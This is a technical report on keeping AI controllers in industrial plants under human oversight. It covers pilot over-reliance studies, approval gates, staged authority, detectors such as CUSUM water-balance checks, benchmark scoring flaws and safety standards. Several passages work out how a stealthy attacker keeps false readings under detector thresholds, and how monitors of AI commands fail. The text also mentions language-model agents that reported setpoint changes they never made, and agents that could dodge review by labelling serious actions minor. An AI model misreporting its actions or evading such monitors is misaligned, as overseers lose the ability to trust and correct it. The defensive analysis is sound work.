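Airline pilots, like control-room operators, supervise automated equipment and sometimes have to decide quickly. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) gave 32 professional pilots a tool for choosing an alternative airport. Each pilot used one of four versions in a flight simulator, with eight pilots per version.

In one scenario, the destination airport, Hamburg, closed about an hour before landing. The tool recommended Hanover, which was a poor choice because many other diverted flights would be heading there. The tool didn't account for traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it used only the factors in its table.

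| Version of the tool | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Data only, no AI | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Coloured warnings about airports, also shown in normal flight | 4 of 8 |
| Warnings in normal flight, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

The pilots had a median of 2,500 flying hours, could choose any airport, were under no time pressure and could have asked air traffic control about congestion. They had everything that real approval requires, but most of those who saw only recommendations still missed the problem. The two in that group who considered traffic had both set the recommendations aside and reasoned for themselves.

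With eight pilots per group, the size of the effect is very uncertain. Only the difference between recommendations and no AI was statistically significant, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 0.92 to 39. Hanover was also among the airline's stated preferences, which made it more tempting. The tool used a hand-tuned scoring formula instead of a learned model, but this probably made little difference, since the pilots couldn't easily see how the tool reached its results.

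Recommendations didn't always save time either. After an engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided about 85 seconds sooner on average than pilots without AI, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In a medical emergency, pilots with recommendations were about as fast as those without AI, apparently because they had to check the advice first. Pilots who had also seen the warnings during normal flight decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, again just short of significance. An operator who has followed the tank all shift may likewise judge a recommendation faster than one who has just come to the screen in response to an alarm.

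The evidence from process control rooms is harder to interpret. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) reports that an AI support system reduced operators' perceived workload and increased their situational awareness, or grasp of what is happening in the plant. The result may depend on how researchers measure awareness. People who follow advice can respond faster and feel well informed, yet still do badly when asked about the plant's state mid-task.

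### Do explanations help?

Designers often add explanations to help operators recognise bad advice from an AI. According to the research summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem unaided.

An explanation such as "demand will rise at 7 a.m., so fill the tank to 4 m now" would sound just as reasonable if an attacker had falsified the demand records. A more useful display would show the level reading and its age, the second gauge's reading and the demand forecast, because the operator can check each of these. It would also list factors left out of the AI's calculation, such as planned work downstream.

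The pilots wanted this kind of information. Seventeen of the 32 asked what exactly the tool took into account, while only three asked why it had recommended a particular airport. Bye doesn't expect that an AI's inner workings can be explained, but thinks the reasons for its conclusions might be. CISA encourages plants to try explanation tools but calls it an open question whether these tools are adequate for OT.

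Showing people more of the automation's reasoning may not change their behaviour. *Effect of ATC Automation Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories* describes an air traffic control experiment with 16 participants. One group saw the variables behind the automation's advice, and the other had to infer them. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they accepted the advice or in their workload. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect, and acceptance rates alone don't measure how well people judged the advice.

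Explanations therefore seem to improve judgement mainly when they make checking easier. Otherwise, they may only increase confidence. Even a display without recommendations can mislead. Zhang and colleagues' tool marked slightly wet runways in red, and some pilots turned towards Hanover because of the marks, although they considered the wet runways safe.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. The tank's operator could enter a preferred level before seeing the recommendation. This is slower, and Zhang and colleagues note that such measures make tools less pleasant to use, but it seems manageable for a few setpoint changes per shift.

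### When a person makes things worse

In some loops, waiting for approval can cause an accident. Suppose the tank is at 4 m with full inflow and no demand, and the AI correctly requests approval to stop the inflow. If the operator takes 90 seconds to approve, the level rises by 0.54 m and passes the limit. A request for more water can wait much longer, since even at maximum demand a tank at 3 m takes 25 minutes to empty. The plant could therefore require approval to increase the inflow but let the AI reduce it immediately.

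People also reject good advice from AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues, which found under-reliance on AI more common than over-reliance. The nervous operators at Yokkaichi might have refused some good valve movements if they had needed to approve each one.

This is a good argument against assuming that a person always adds safety, but the harm from each kind of mistake also matters. Refusing a good energy-saving setpoint wastes some electricity, while accepting a bad one may overfill the tank. Over-reliance could therefore do more damage even if it is rarer. When the AI's request is protective, as with the cut in inflow, wrongly refusing it can be the more harmful mistake.

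In fast loops, people are more useful if they set limits in advance and an automatic gate applies them to each command. CISA advises plants to limit active AI control without a person in the loop, and suggests using safety thresholds or alternative sensors to create points where a person can step in. On the tank, the system could alert the operator whenever the level passes 3.5 m, instead of requiring approval for every change of inflow. Bye thinks people will always be needed because some design assumptions will fail, and argues that engineers must design the operator's role from the start.

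### Gaining and losing authority

Plants can also limit the harm from a bad model by increasing its authority in stages. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools in a power-grid control room. It offers several plans for relieving congestion on the grid, and operators keep full control. The paper recommends introducing such tools gradually so that operators can learn and develop trust. Trust can also grow without good reason, however, so evidence should decide when an AI gets more authority. For the tank, the stages might look like this:

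| Mode | What the AI may do | Evidence needed for more authority |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Recommend a level after operators record their own choice | Six months of advice at least as good as the operators' choices |
| Supervisory | Set the level between 2 m and 3.5 m | Six more months with few gate refusals and no unexplained setpoints |
| Autonomous | Set the inflow within the gate's limits | None, but reviews continue |

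The periods are only illustrative, and engineers would learn little from six quiet months about how the AI handles a drought or a burst main. A high acceptance rate isn't good evidence that the advice is sound either, because operators with automation bias accept bad advice too. Engineers also can't learn from advisory mode what would have happened if operators had followed the recommendations they refused, so they would have to test those in simulation.

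Several events should trigger a step back:

- Engineers install a new model or modify the plant.
- Conditions leave the validated operating range, meaning those for which there is evidence that the AI works.
- The gate refuses more requests in a day than a preset number.
- The level gauges disagree.
- Operators miss too many bad recommendations in training.

The right response depends on the trigger. A new model should return to advisory mode, because the good record came from the previous model. If the gauges disagree, the plant should withdraw the AI altogether and shut the inflow until staff know the real level, since the PID loop may rely on the faulty gauge. If operators are failing to catch bad advice, advisory mode gives little protection, so the plant should give them more practice and tighten the AI's limits in the meantime. Software can automatically reduce the AI's authority in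 urgent cases, but a person should decide on every increase.

### The May 2026 guidance on AI agents

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends a similar progression for AI agents. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. Organisations should evaluate each agent continuously, expand its autonomy in steps and reduce its authority after failures.

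The agencies also want people to approve high-impact actions in advance. System designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, because an agent that made this decision could avoid review by treating a serious action as minor. The agencies acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. In August, after an incident involving an AI agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice on low-risk tasks and human review.

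The May guidance is mainly for office IT. Its examples include agents that approve purchases, sort customer complaints and install software updates, and it refers readers to the December 2025 guidance for AI governance in OT. It also focuses on language-model agents, so it says little about learned controllers like the one at Yokkaichi.

Some of its advice needs adapting for a plant. The agencies want an agent to stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. On the tank, the agent would also have to hand over to the fallback controller when it stops, because the pump might otherwise stay at full inflow. They also recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that staff can restore one that works, but restoring the software doesn't reverse physical damage such as a flood.

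The limit to low-risk tasks needs little change to apply to industrial plants. Taken strictly, it would let a language-model agent draft the tank's maintenance plan but not set its inflow, at least where an overflow could hurt someone. Other cases are less clear, such as Joo and Kim's agents, which changed air-handling setpoints on a working plant. Whether that counts as low-risk depends largely on what is in the room that the air handlers serve.

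## Detecting attacks and faults from observed behaviour

A decision gate and an approving operator each assess one decision at a time, so they can miss some faults and attacks that show up only over many readings. For example, a tank's level may keep rising slightly less than it should for the amount of water pumped in. Behaviour-based detection compares what the plant and the AI component do over time with what they should be doing, and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. The expected behaviour can come from past data, a written specification or the physics of the process. An alarm doesn't block anything by itself, so its value depends on how many other alarms are false and whether anyone can act in time.

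### Baselines, specifications and physics

Software can learn a baseline from records of normal operation and flag whatever departs from it. On the tank, it might learn that the level usually falls between 6 and 9 a.m. and raise an alarm if it rises instead. Nobody has to describe an attack in advance, so this method can catch new ones. It also flags harmless behaviour it hasn't seen before, and it treats anything in its training records as normal. CISA calls the method highly effective in OT, where systems change little, but warns that the learning period must cover every operating mode. If the tank's records don't include a cleaning day, the first cleaning will set off an alarm.

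Engineers can write a specification of what the plant may do, and software then flags everything else. One rule might be that the pump must never run while its outlet valve is closed. Such rules need no training data, and an operator can see at once why an alarm went off. But they miss problems the engineers didn't think of and harmful behaviour that the rules allow.

Physics-based detection models the process with equations, such as the water balance that links the tank's flows to its level. The residual is the difference between the model's predictions and the sensor readings. A large residual can expose a false reading that looks normal on its own. For example, a level of 3.4 m is normal for this tank, but not if the level was 3.1 m a minute earlier and the pump was off.

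All three methods can monitor the AI's commands as well as the plant.

| Expectation | Warning sign in the plant | Warning sign in the AI's commands |
|---|---|---|
| Learned baseline | The level rises at an hour when it usually falls | The AI changes the inflow ten times an hour instead of twice |
| Specification | The pump runs against a closed valve | The AI requests water during a scheduled cleaning |
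| Physics | The level rises more slowly than the flows imply | The flow meter doesn't show the inflow that the AI requested |

Checking a process against physical predictions is a poor way to judge whether a command was sensible. Suppose an altered AI model requests full inflow when the tank is already well supplied. The pump delivers it, the level rises by the predicted 6 mm per second, and the residual stays at zero. Comparing the command with a baseline of the AI's past commands might reveal the problem, but engineers would have to rebuild that baseline whenever they retrained the model.

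If the model always gives the same output for the same input, engineers can instead run an approved copy on a separate computer and compare the two sets of commands. A difference would suggest an altered model or a faulty server. However, both copies would make the same mistake if they received the same false level reading. The method also suits language-model agents badly because their answers vary. For agents, comparing their reports with the command log is more practical. This would have exposed the setpoint changes that Joo and Kim's agents reported but never made.

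### The tank's water balance

Suppose a detector checks the tank once a minute. It calculates how much the level should have changed:

expected change = (inflow − outflow) × 60 ÷ 10

If the pump delivers 0.03 m³/s and users draw 0.01 m³/s, the level should rise by 0.12 m in a minute. If the sensor shows a rise of only 0.10 m, the residual r is 0.02 m. The detector uses only the size of r, so a reading that rises too fast counts the same as one that rises too slowly.

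The simplest test raises an alarm whenever r exceeds a threshold. Another approach is to add up the residuals, so that small errors count if they persist:

S = max(0, S + r − 0.005)

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds 0.05 m. The 0.005 m allows for ordinary noise, which would otherwise make S climb even when the tank is working normally. S can't fall below zero, so a quiet week doesn't make the detector slower to respond to an attack. Statisticians call this a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test.

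Suppose the level reading falls behind the real level by 0.02 m every minute. Each minute then adds 0.015 m to S, and the detector raises an alarm in the fourth minute.

| Minute | Total error in the reading | S | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 m | 0.015 m | No |
| 2 | 0.04 m | 0.030 m | No |
| 3 | 0.06 m | 0.045 m | No |
| 4 | 0.08 m | 0.060 m | Yes |

If the sensor drifts by only 0.004 m a minute, the detector never detects it, because the residual is smaller than the allowance and S stays at zero. After 50 minutes the reading is 0.2 m too low, which is the error that caused the gate to admit full inflow when the real level was 4.3 m.

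Engineers could reduce the allowance to 0.003 m. The drift would then add 0.001 m a minute, and the alarm would come in the 51st minute, when the reading was slightly more than 0.2 m out. A smaller allowance would also cause more false alarms. An inflow meter that reads 1 per cent too high at full flow produces a mismatch of 0.0036 m a minute, almost as much as the drifting sensor. Engineers can't tell from the water balance alone which instrument is wrong. A second level gauge is a better defence against slow drift, because the difference between the two gauges grows with the total error.

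### Harm without an alarm

An attacker who knows a detector's threshold and allowance can keep false readings within both. Researchers usually grade detectors by the share of attacks they catch, but every detector scores zero against this attacker. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) therefore proposes measuring how much harm the attacker can do without setting off an alarm.

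One measure of a detector's performance plots the largest deviation that an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time, such as metres of water level per minute, against the average time between false alarms. Lowering the detection threshold forces the attacker to follow normal behaviour more closely, which limits the harm but makes false alarms more frequent. One detector is better than another if it allows less harm for the same average time between false alarms.

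On the example tank, the worst undetected attack starts with an error of 0.055 m, which brings S exactly to its threshold, and then adds 0.005 m a minute. After 50 minutes the reading is wrong by 0.3 m. With the simplest test and a threshold of 0.055 m, the attacker could add 0.055 m every minute and reach an error of 2.75 m in the same time. The comparison is a little unfair to the simple test, which would also give fewer false alarms.

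Urbina and colleagues compared the tests at equal false-alarm rates and still found the cumulative test better. They used Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. One of its tanks overflows at 1.1 m, and its PLC closes the inlet when the reading reaches 0.8 m, so a reading 0.3 m too low can make the tank overflow. The researchers used the same kind of water balance and tried 20 undetected attacks of about 40 minutes each. The simple test prevented overflow only at thresholds low enough to cause many false alarms. The cumulative test prevented it at a setting that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes.

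Urbina and colleagues consider that rate tolerable, but it means more than eight false alarms a day from one tank. The rate is also a rough estimate, because it is based on about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation.

A better model can also slow an undetected attack, even if it doesn't prevent it. In another stage of the testbed, a pump doses the water with acid, and a pH below 5 would damage the filter membranes. An undetected attacker needed less than three minutes to push the pH that low against the two simpler models and more than five against the most detailed one. Data from a large US water utility showed a similar benefit from modelling related signals together, as long as the attacker controlled only one of them.

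The ordinary controller can also limit the damage. In a simulated power grid, an attacker tampered with the equipment that regulates the grid's frequency. A controller that responded only to the current error let a large deviation persist. One that also responded to accumulated error, as the integral part of a PID loop does, eventually brought the frequency back to normal. Responding to accumulated error didn't help when the attacker falsified the sensor readings instead, because the controller then corrected towards the wrong value.

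An attacker who controls all the sensors and actuators can keep every residual at zero while moving the plant to any state. On the tank, an attacker could satisfy the water balance by falsifying only the level and outflow readings so that they agree. Physics-based detection therefore works best when it receives some of its measurements by a path that an intruder in the control network can't alter.

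### How many alarms are real

Detection papers often report a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent. A detector that checks once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year, so that rate produces about 526 false alarms, or ten a week. If the tank has one real attack or serious fault that year and the detector catches it, only one alarm in 527 is real.

This is the base-rate problem. When real events are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. The number of false alarms also depends on how often the detector checks. At one check a second, the same 0.1 per cent rate would give more than 31,000 false alarms a year. Urbina and colleagues prefer to report the average time between false alarms, because staff can picture one alarm an hour more easily than a probability per decision.

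The yearly total may overstate the disruption, since false alarms tend to cluster. One bad hour might produce 40, and staff would investigate only once. But a plant has many control loops, and a hundred detectors like the tank's would produce about 144 false alarms a day.

The tank's detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.002 per cent to produce only one false alarm a month. Engineers can raise the threshold, though this lets an attacker do more harm, or require two independent signs of trouble before the alarm sounds. CISA considers operators' help essential for reducing false alarms. An operator may know, for example, that the mismatch every Tuesday comes from a tanker that fills up downstream of the flow meter.

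### The SWaT recordings

Most of the evidence on learned detectors comes from a few public recordings, and the best-known was made on the SWaT testbed. Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) describe it in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*. They ran the testbed continuously for 11 days, operating it normally for seven and attacking it during the other four. The historian recorded 51 sensors and actuators once a second.

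Goh and colleagues report 36 attacks in the dataset, while the university's page for it, SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, gives 41. Studies that report the share of attacks detected may therefore be using different totals.

The attacks lasted from a few minutes to an hour. In one, the researchers switched off the pump that empties the first tank and froze the tank's level reading at 700 mm for 12 minutes to try to make the tank overflow. The readings took nearly two hours to settle. This complicates scoring, because an alarm during the recovery reflects a real disturbance but may count as false.

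Even the data from normal operation needs care. Goh and colleagues started with every tank empty, and the plant took five to six hours to reach its usual state. A detector trained on those hours will treat an empty tank as normal.

### Point adjustment

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance with an F1 score. It combines precision, the share of flagged readings that belong to attacks, with recall, the share of attack readings that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1. By 2022 many papers reported scores above 0.9, but most of them first applied a rule called point adjustment. Under this rule, every reading in an attack counts as detected if the detector flags even one of them.

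The rule is sensible in that one alarm may be enough to send an operator to the tank, but it can greatly inflate scores. Suppose an attack lasts ten minutes, with one reading a second, and a detector flags 1 per cent of all readings at random. The chance that it flags at least one of the 600 attack readings is 1 − 0.99^600, or about 99.8 per cent. It flags about six of them, but all 600 count as detected. If 12 per cent of the readings belong to such attacks, roughly the proportion in SWaT's test data, the detector's F1 score is about 0.96.

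Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, tested this on real recordings. They compared seven trained detectors with random scores and with an untrained neural network. The table shows some of their results on SWaT.

| Method | F1 with point adjustment | F1 without |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.969 | 0.216 |
| Untrained network | 0.869 | 0.789 |
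| GDN (trained) | 0.935 | 0.81 |
| USAD (trained) | 0.846 | 0.791 |
| THOC (trained) | 0.880 | 0.612 |

With point adjustment, random scores beat all seven trained detectors. Without it, five of the seven did worse than the untrained network. That network's output is always close to zero, so its anomaly score just measures how large the readings are, and many of the attacks in these recordings involve unusually large values. Kim and colleagues also used whichever threshold gave each method its best score on the test data. Plant operators can't do this because they have to set the threshold before the attack.

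Point adjustment also hides detection delay, because an alarm in the last second of a ten-minute attack scores the same as one in the first. The example tank can overfill in less than five minutes, so the late alarm would be useless there.

As a compromise, Kim and colleagues proposed PA%K, which gives a detector credit for a whole attack only if it flags more than K per cent of the attack's readings. On SWaT, the average score over all values of K was 0.88 for a trained network and 0.41 for random scores. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested PA%K and other replacements for point adjustment on six benchmarks. In a single run, random scores rarely came close to the best real detector. When Lyu kept the best of many attempts, several replacements became easy to cheat, one after only three attempts. PA%K and the measures based on precision and recall mostly remained hard to cheat.

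Point adjustment is still in use. *Scale-Robust and Global-Aware Representation Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports point-adjusted F1 scores of about 80 to 95 per cent on SWaT. On another dataset, it reports scores with and without the adjustment, and the best method's score falls from 87.5 to 54.5 per cent without it. According to *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2026), flawed evaluation is the main reason it remains unclear which detectors perform best.

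### Good rankings and useless alarms

In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on SWaT and two other testbeds without point adjustment. They converted each detector's residuals to a common scale and set an alarm threshold that only 1 per cent of the normal training readings exceeded. On SWaT's later recordings, 78 to 80 per cent of the normal readings exceeded it for four of the five detectors. As those four measured it, the plant's normal behaviour had changed since the training period. For the fifth detector, GeCo, which derives explicit process models from normal operation, only 1.3 per cent of the normal readings exceeded the threshold.

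Three of those four detectors still ranked attacks well. Each scored a random attack reading above a random normal reading more than 80 per cent of the time. But with the threshold from training, they would have sounded the alarm almost continuously, so a paper that reported only the ranking would make them look more useful than they were.

Updating a detector's baseline as the plant changes can help, but a long attack can then become part of the baseline. When Shi and colleagues updated GeCo's baseline on SWaT, its ranking score fell from 0.887 to 0.518, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Across all 15 combinations of detector and testbed, the average score was 0.751 with no updates, 0.759 with updates in every case and 0.809 with updates only in cases selected by a screening test. That test used the whole recording after the event, so a running plant couldn't have applied it in the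 same way.

Learned detectors can themselves be deceived, for example by attack data in their training records. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) examines this problem.

### From one plant to another

A detector that does well on SWaT may do worse on another testbed, even one at the same university. WADI, the university's water distribution testbed, has 123 sensors and actuators, and SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* lists 14 days of normal operation and two days with 15 attacks. The detector in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) had an F1 score of 0.832 on SWaT but 0.615 on WADI, partly because three of WADI's attacks change the readings by less than the normal noise. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) reports a similar 58 per cent on WADI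 for a different detector, and 73 per cent on HAI, a testbed that combines real controllers with simulation.

*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) is probably the most useful comparison of detectors for a plant owner. Blakely, of Argonne National Laboratory, tested 11 detectors on data from a simulated chemical process and from a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. The study added the same types of artificial disturbance to both datasets, scaled to each plant's normal range. Some disturbances imitated an operator's small setpoint changes, which a corrupted AI in supervisory mode might also make. Others changed related readings together so that they still looked physically consistent.

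Blakely fixed the false-alarm rate at 0.1 per cent in advance, as a plant would have to. On the simulator, at the second of four levels of severity, the classical statistical detectors caught everything in six of the seven types of disturbance, while the neural networks caught 89 per cent or more in only two. On the real facility, detection rates fell by uneven amounts and the neural networks had the lowest rates, but detectors that did well on the simulator still tended to do better than the others. An engineer can therefore use a simulator to shortlist detectors, but not to predict how many attacks they will catch.

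These disturbances were synthetic, and Blakely didn't adapt them to each detector as the attacker described by Urbina and colleagues would, so the detection rates are probably optimistic. But the drop matches earlier work by Hartung and colleagues, which Blakely cites. They tested thirty methods and found that average scores on two pilot plants were far below those usually published for a simulator.

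Engineers can also adapt a detector to its new plant. In *Medoid Prototype Alignment for Cross-Plant Unknown Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Wang (2026) transferred detectors of malicious network traffic between a gas system and a water storage system, and reached an average F1 score of 0.838 on attacks of unknown types. Transfer worked better in one direction than in the other. These results are encouraging, but two systems are a small sample, and network traffic is a different kind of evidence from tank levels.

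### What the datasets leave out

The shortage of realistic data affects the whole field. In *A Roadmap to Available ICS Datasets and Testbeds for Cybersecurity Research*, Alqahtani and Hammoudeh (2026) reviewed testbeds, digital twins (virtual copies of physical systems) and public datasets from water, power, gas, rail and other industries. They found too few datasets based on real operational traffic, too few modern attacks and no standard way to evaluate detectors. Each study tends to use its own data, attacks and measures, so results are hard to compare.

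They advise researchers to choose a dataset for its fit with the question rather than its popularity, and to test each detector in several environments. Recorded data is good for training and comparing detectors, but researchers cannot use it to try a new attack or see how the plant would have responded to an alarm. Testbeds and digital twins allow both.

The gap is larger for AI components. The attacks listed in the survey's comparison of datasets include false data, replayed readings and denial of service, but not an altered control model or a misled language-model agent. A detector that does well on these datasets can recognise some kinds of tampering with a conventional plant, but how well it would recognise a corrupted AI from its commands is mostly untested.

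### When the harm comes first

A correct alarm can still come too late. Suppose the tank is at 3 m, the AI has chosen full inflow, nobody is drawing water, and the level reading falls a further 0.02 m behind the true level each minute. The detector raises its alarm after 240 seconds, and the tank reaches its limit ten seconds later, well before the fallback controller can shut the inflow. Even if the alarm triggers the fallback controller automatically, the level could reach 4.8 m.

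A gate would have limited the inflow well before then, though it would have used the same false reading. That reading is only 0.08 m too low when the alarm sounds. If engineers set the gate's limit at 4.4 m instead of 4.5 m and let the alarm trigger the fallback controller, the tank stays within its real limit. The gate handles the fast danger, and the detector catches the reading error before it exceeds the gate's 0.1 m margin.

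This works less well against an attacker who stays below the alarm threshold. The undetected error can reach at most 0.3 m after 50 minutes. A gate limit of 4.2 m would cover that if somebody compared the reading with an independent gauge every 50 minutes. With one comparison per eight-hour shift, the error could grow to 2.45 m, which no practical margin would cover, so the comparison would have to be automatic.

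False alarms also trigger an automatic response, ten times a week at the rate calculated earlier. Urbina and colleagues argue that engineers who automate responses should measure the harm from false responses instead of counting false alarms. In earlier work, some of them ensured that a response to a false alarm could never drive the process into an unsafe state. Shutting the tank's inflow meets that test if overflow is the only danger. When the tank is at 3 m, users downstream have at least 25 minutes of water left, so a false alarm does little harm if staff restore the inflow within that time. On a distillation column, needlessly withdrawing the AI might spoil hours of production, so the owner would want stronger evidence before automating the withdrawal.

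CISA advises owners to decide in advance when to isolate OT systems or shut them down. A compromise of the safety network may justify stopping the plant at once, even though a shutdown costs money, because people could die if the safety system is disabled. If the intruder has reached only a disconnected engineering workstation, the plant may keep running.

Alarms are most useful when harm builds up over hours or days, because the operators have time to check the alarm, find the cause and correct it. For example, a pump that an AI switches too often wears out gradually, and a corrupted demand forecast may waste electricity every night for weeks. Alarms won't help, however, if operators have learned to ignore the detector after hundreds of false ones.

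## What compliance with standards and laws shows

An owner who has installed a gate, trained the operators and tuned a detector may still have to convince a regulator, an insurer or a customer that these measures are good enough. The usual evidence is compliance with a standard or a law. That evidence covers only what the assessors examined, which is often the software around an AI model, or the company that runs it, and not the model's decisions.

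| Regime | What the assessor examines | Result | What it shows about the tank's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISA/IEC 62443 | A product's security functions and how the supplier develops it | Certificate for a product version | Intruders would find the server hard to tamper with |
| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | The hardware, software and design of a safety function | Safety integrity level (SIL) | How reliably the safety system would stop the pump after a bad decision |
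| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's procedures for managing AI | Certificate for the company | Named people review the AI and its risks |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security measures over the AI's whole life | Evidence of baseline security | The supplier and owner have guarded against known kinds of attack |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk AI | Risk management, data, records, human oversight, accuracy and security | Declaration of conformity | The provider has tested the AI and documented its limits |

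### Security certificates for products

Suppliers can follow ISA/IEC 62443 without a certificate. To get one, for instance under the ISASecure scheme, a supplier submits a product and records of how its engineers design, test and repair software. A certifier compares the development process with part 4-1 of the standard, which covers practices such as threat modelling, security testing and handling reported flaws. The certifier also tests the product against part 4-2, which lists functions such as checking users' identities, keeping logs and protecting stored data. The certificate names the product version and the security level it can support.

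These tests give useful evidence that the tank's inference server can resist an intruder, but they don't cover whether full inflow is a sensible choice at 4 m. If the supplier retrains the model and changes nothing else on the server, the logins, logs and file protection work as before and the security evidence still holds, but the AI may fill the tank quite differently. A change to the login software could require a new assessment even if the inflow decisions stay the same.

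### Safety integrity levels

Functional safety standards come closer to measuring outcomes. IEC 61508 is the general standard, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Engineers start from a hazard, such as an overflowing tank, and work out how far a safety function has to reduce the risk. The required reduction determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL). Each SIL has a failure limit, which takes one of two forms depending on how often the plant needs the function.

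| SIL | Needed at most once a year: must fail less than | Needed more often: must fail dangerously less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 time in 10 | once in 100,000 hours |
| 2 | 1 time in 100 | once in 1 million hours |
| 3 | 1 time in 1,000 | once in 10 million hours |
| 4 | 1 time in 10,000 | once in 100 million hours |

For the hardware, an assessor collects failure data on each sensor, relay and valve and calculates how often the whole function would fail. Software doesn't wear out, so the standards treat its faults as design mistakes and require stricter development methods at higher SILs.

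The tank's safety integrity level (SIL) applies to its safety instrumented system. It gives no failure rate for the AI, but the AI can change which SIL the tank needs. Suppose the owner will tolerate one overflow in 2,000 years, and under the old controls the level reached the safety trip once in ten years. The safety system can then fail no more than once in every 200 times it is needed, which falls within SIL 2. A new AI fills the tank closer to its limit, so the level reaches the trip once a year. Now the safety system can fail no more than once in 2,000 times, which requires SIL 3. If the owner keeps the old safety system, the tank could overflow once in 200 years, ten times as often as the owner will tolerate, even though the system's certificate is still valid.

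IEC 61511 also bars engineers from assuming that a control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless the system itself meets the safety standard. Even if tests suggest that the tank's AI fails less often, they do not justify a weaker safety system. The rule is crude, but it keeps owners from relying on failure rates that nobody has observed for long enough.

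### Learned models in safety functions

Using a learned model inside the safety system is much harder to justify. IEC 61508's software requirements assume that engineers write a specification first and then check the program against it, but a learned model's behaviour comes from training data. The standard advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

In January 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on the problem. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the text unchanged. The report gives an example of a two-part classification, and the first part is how the plant uses the AI.

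| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes decisions within the safety system | A model decides when to cut power to the pump |
| A2 | Supports the safety system without making its decisions | A model looks for faults in the safety system's level sensor |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers to develop the safety system | A language model drafts the shutdown program |
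| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The AI's choice of inflow changes how often the safety system trips |
| D | Is outside the safety function and can't affect it | A model forecasts pump repairs from exported data |

The second part is how well existing methods can deal with the technology. Engineers can develop and review a Class I technology under current functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards cover only some of the work, and engineers have to add other methods, such as extra testing. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. One component can contain technologies from several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the deep-learning model is more likely to be Class II or III.

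The tank's AI seems to belong at level C, because it can raise the number of trips. An owner might argue that the decision gate moves it to level D, since TR 5469 accepts "sufficient segregation and behaviour control" as grounds for that level. Level D is the only level at which TR 5469 accepts any class of AI, including a model that keeps learning in service. But for the argument to hold, the gate would have to keep working when its tank-level reading is wrong, which would require at least an independent sensor.

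TR 5469 contains advice and no requirements, so an assessor can't certify anything against it. Its planned successor, TS 22440, should change that. *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. These requirements cover AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect an AI-controlled system, and AI used to design safety functions. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series also discusses in general terms how security threats can affect safety.

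The standards work is unfinished. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. In August 2026 the catalogue still listed ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) as current. For now, a safety case is easiest to defend when a conventional safety system protects the plant from the AI.

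### Standards written for AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies to organisations that develop or use AI. To be certified, a company writes an AI policy, assesses risks and effects on people, assigns responsibilities and chooses controls. Auditors then read the records and interview staff to check whether the company follows its own procedures.

For the tank, an auditor might check that somebody reviews the model for drift every quarter. A company could pass with a poor model if it recorded the poor results and had a plan to improve them. That is reasonable for a management standard, but a buyer shouldn't read a supplier's certificate as a test result for the product.

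The European standards body ETSI addresses AI systems more directly in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223. It began as a technical specification in April 2025. ETSI adopted the revised text as a European Standard on 8 December that year, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) calls it the first global standard to set minimum security requirements throughout an AI system's life.

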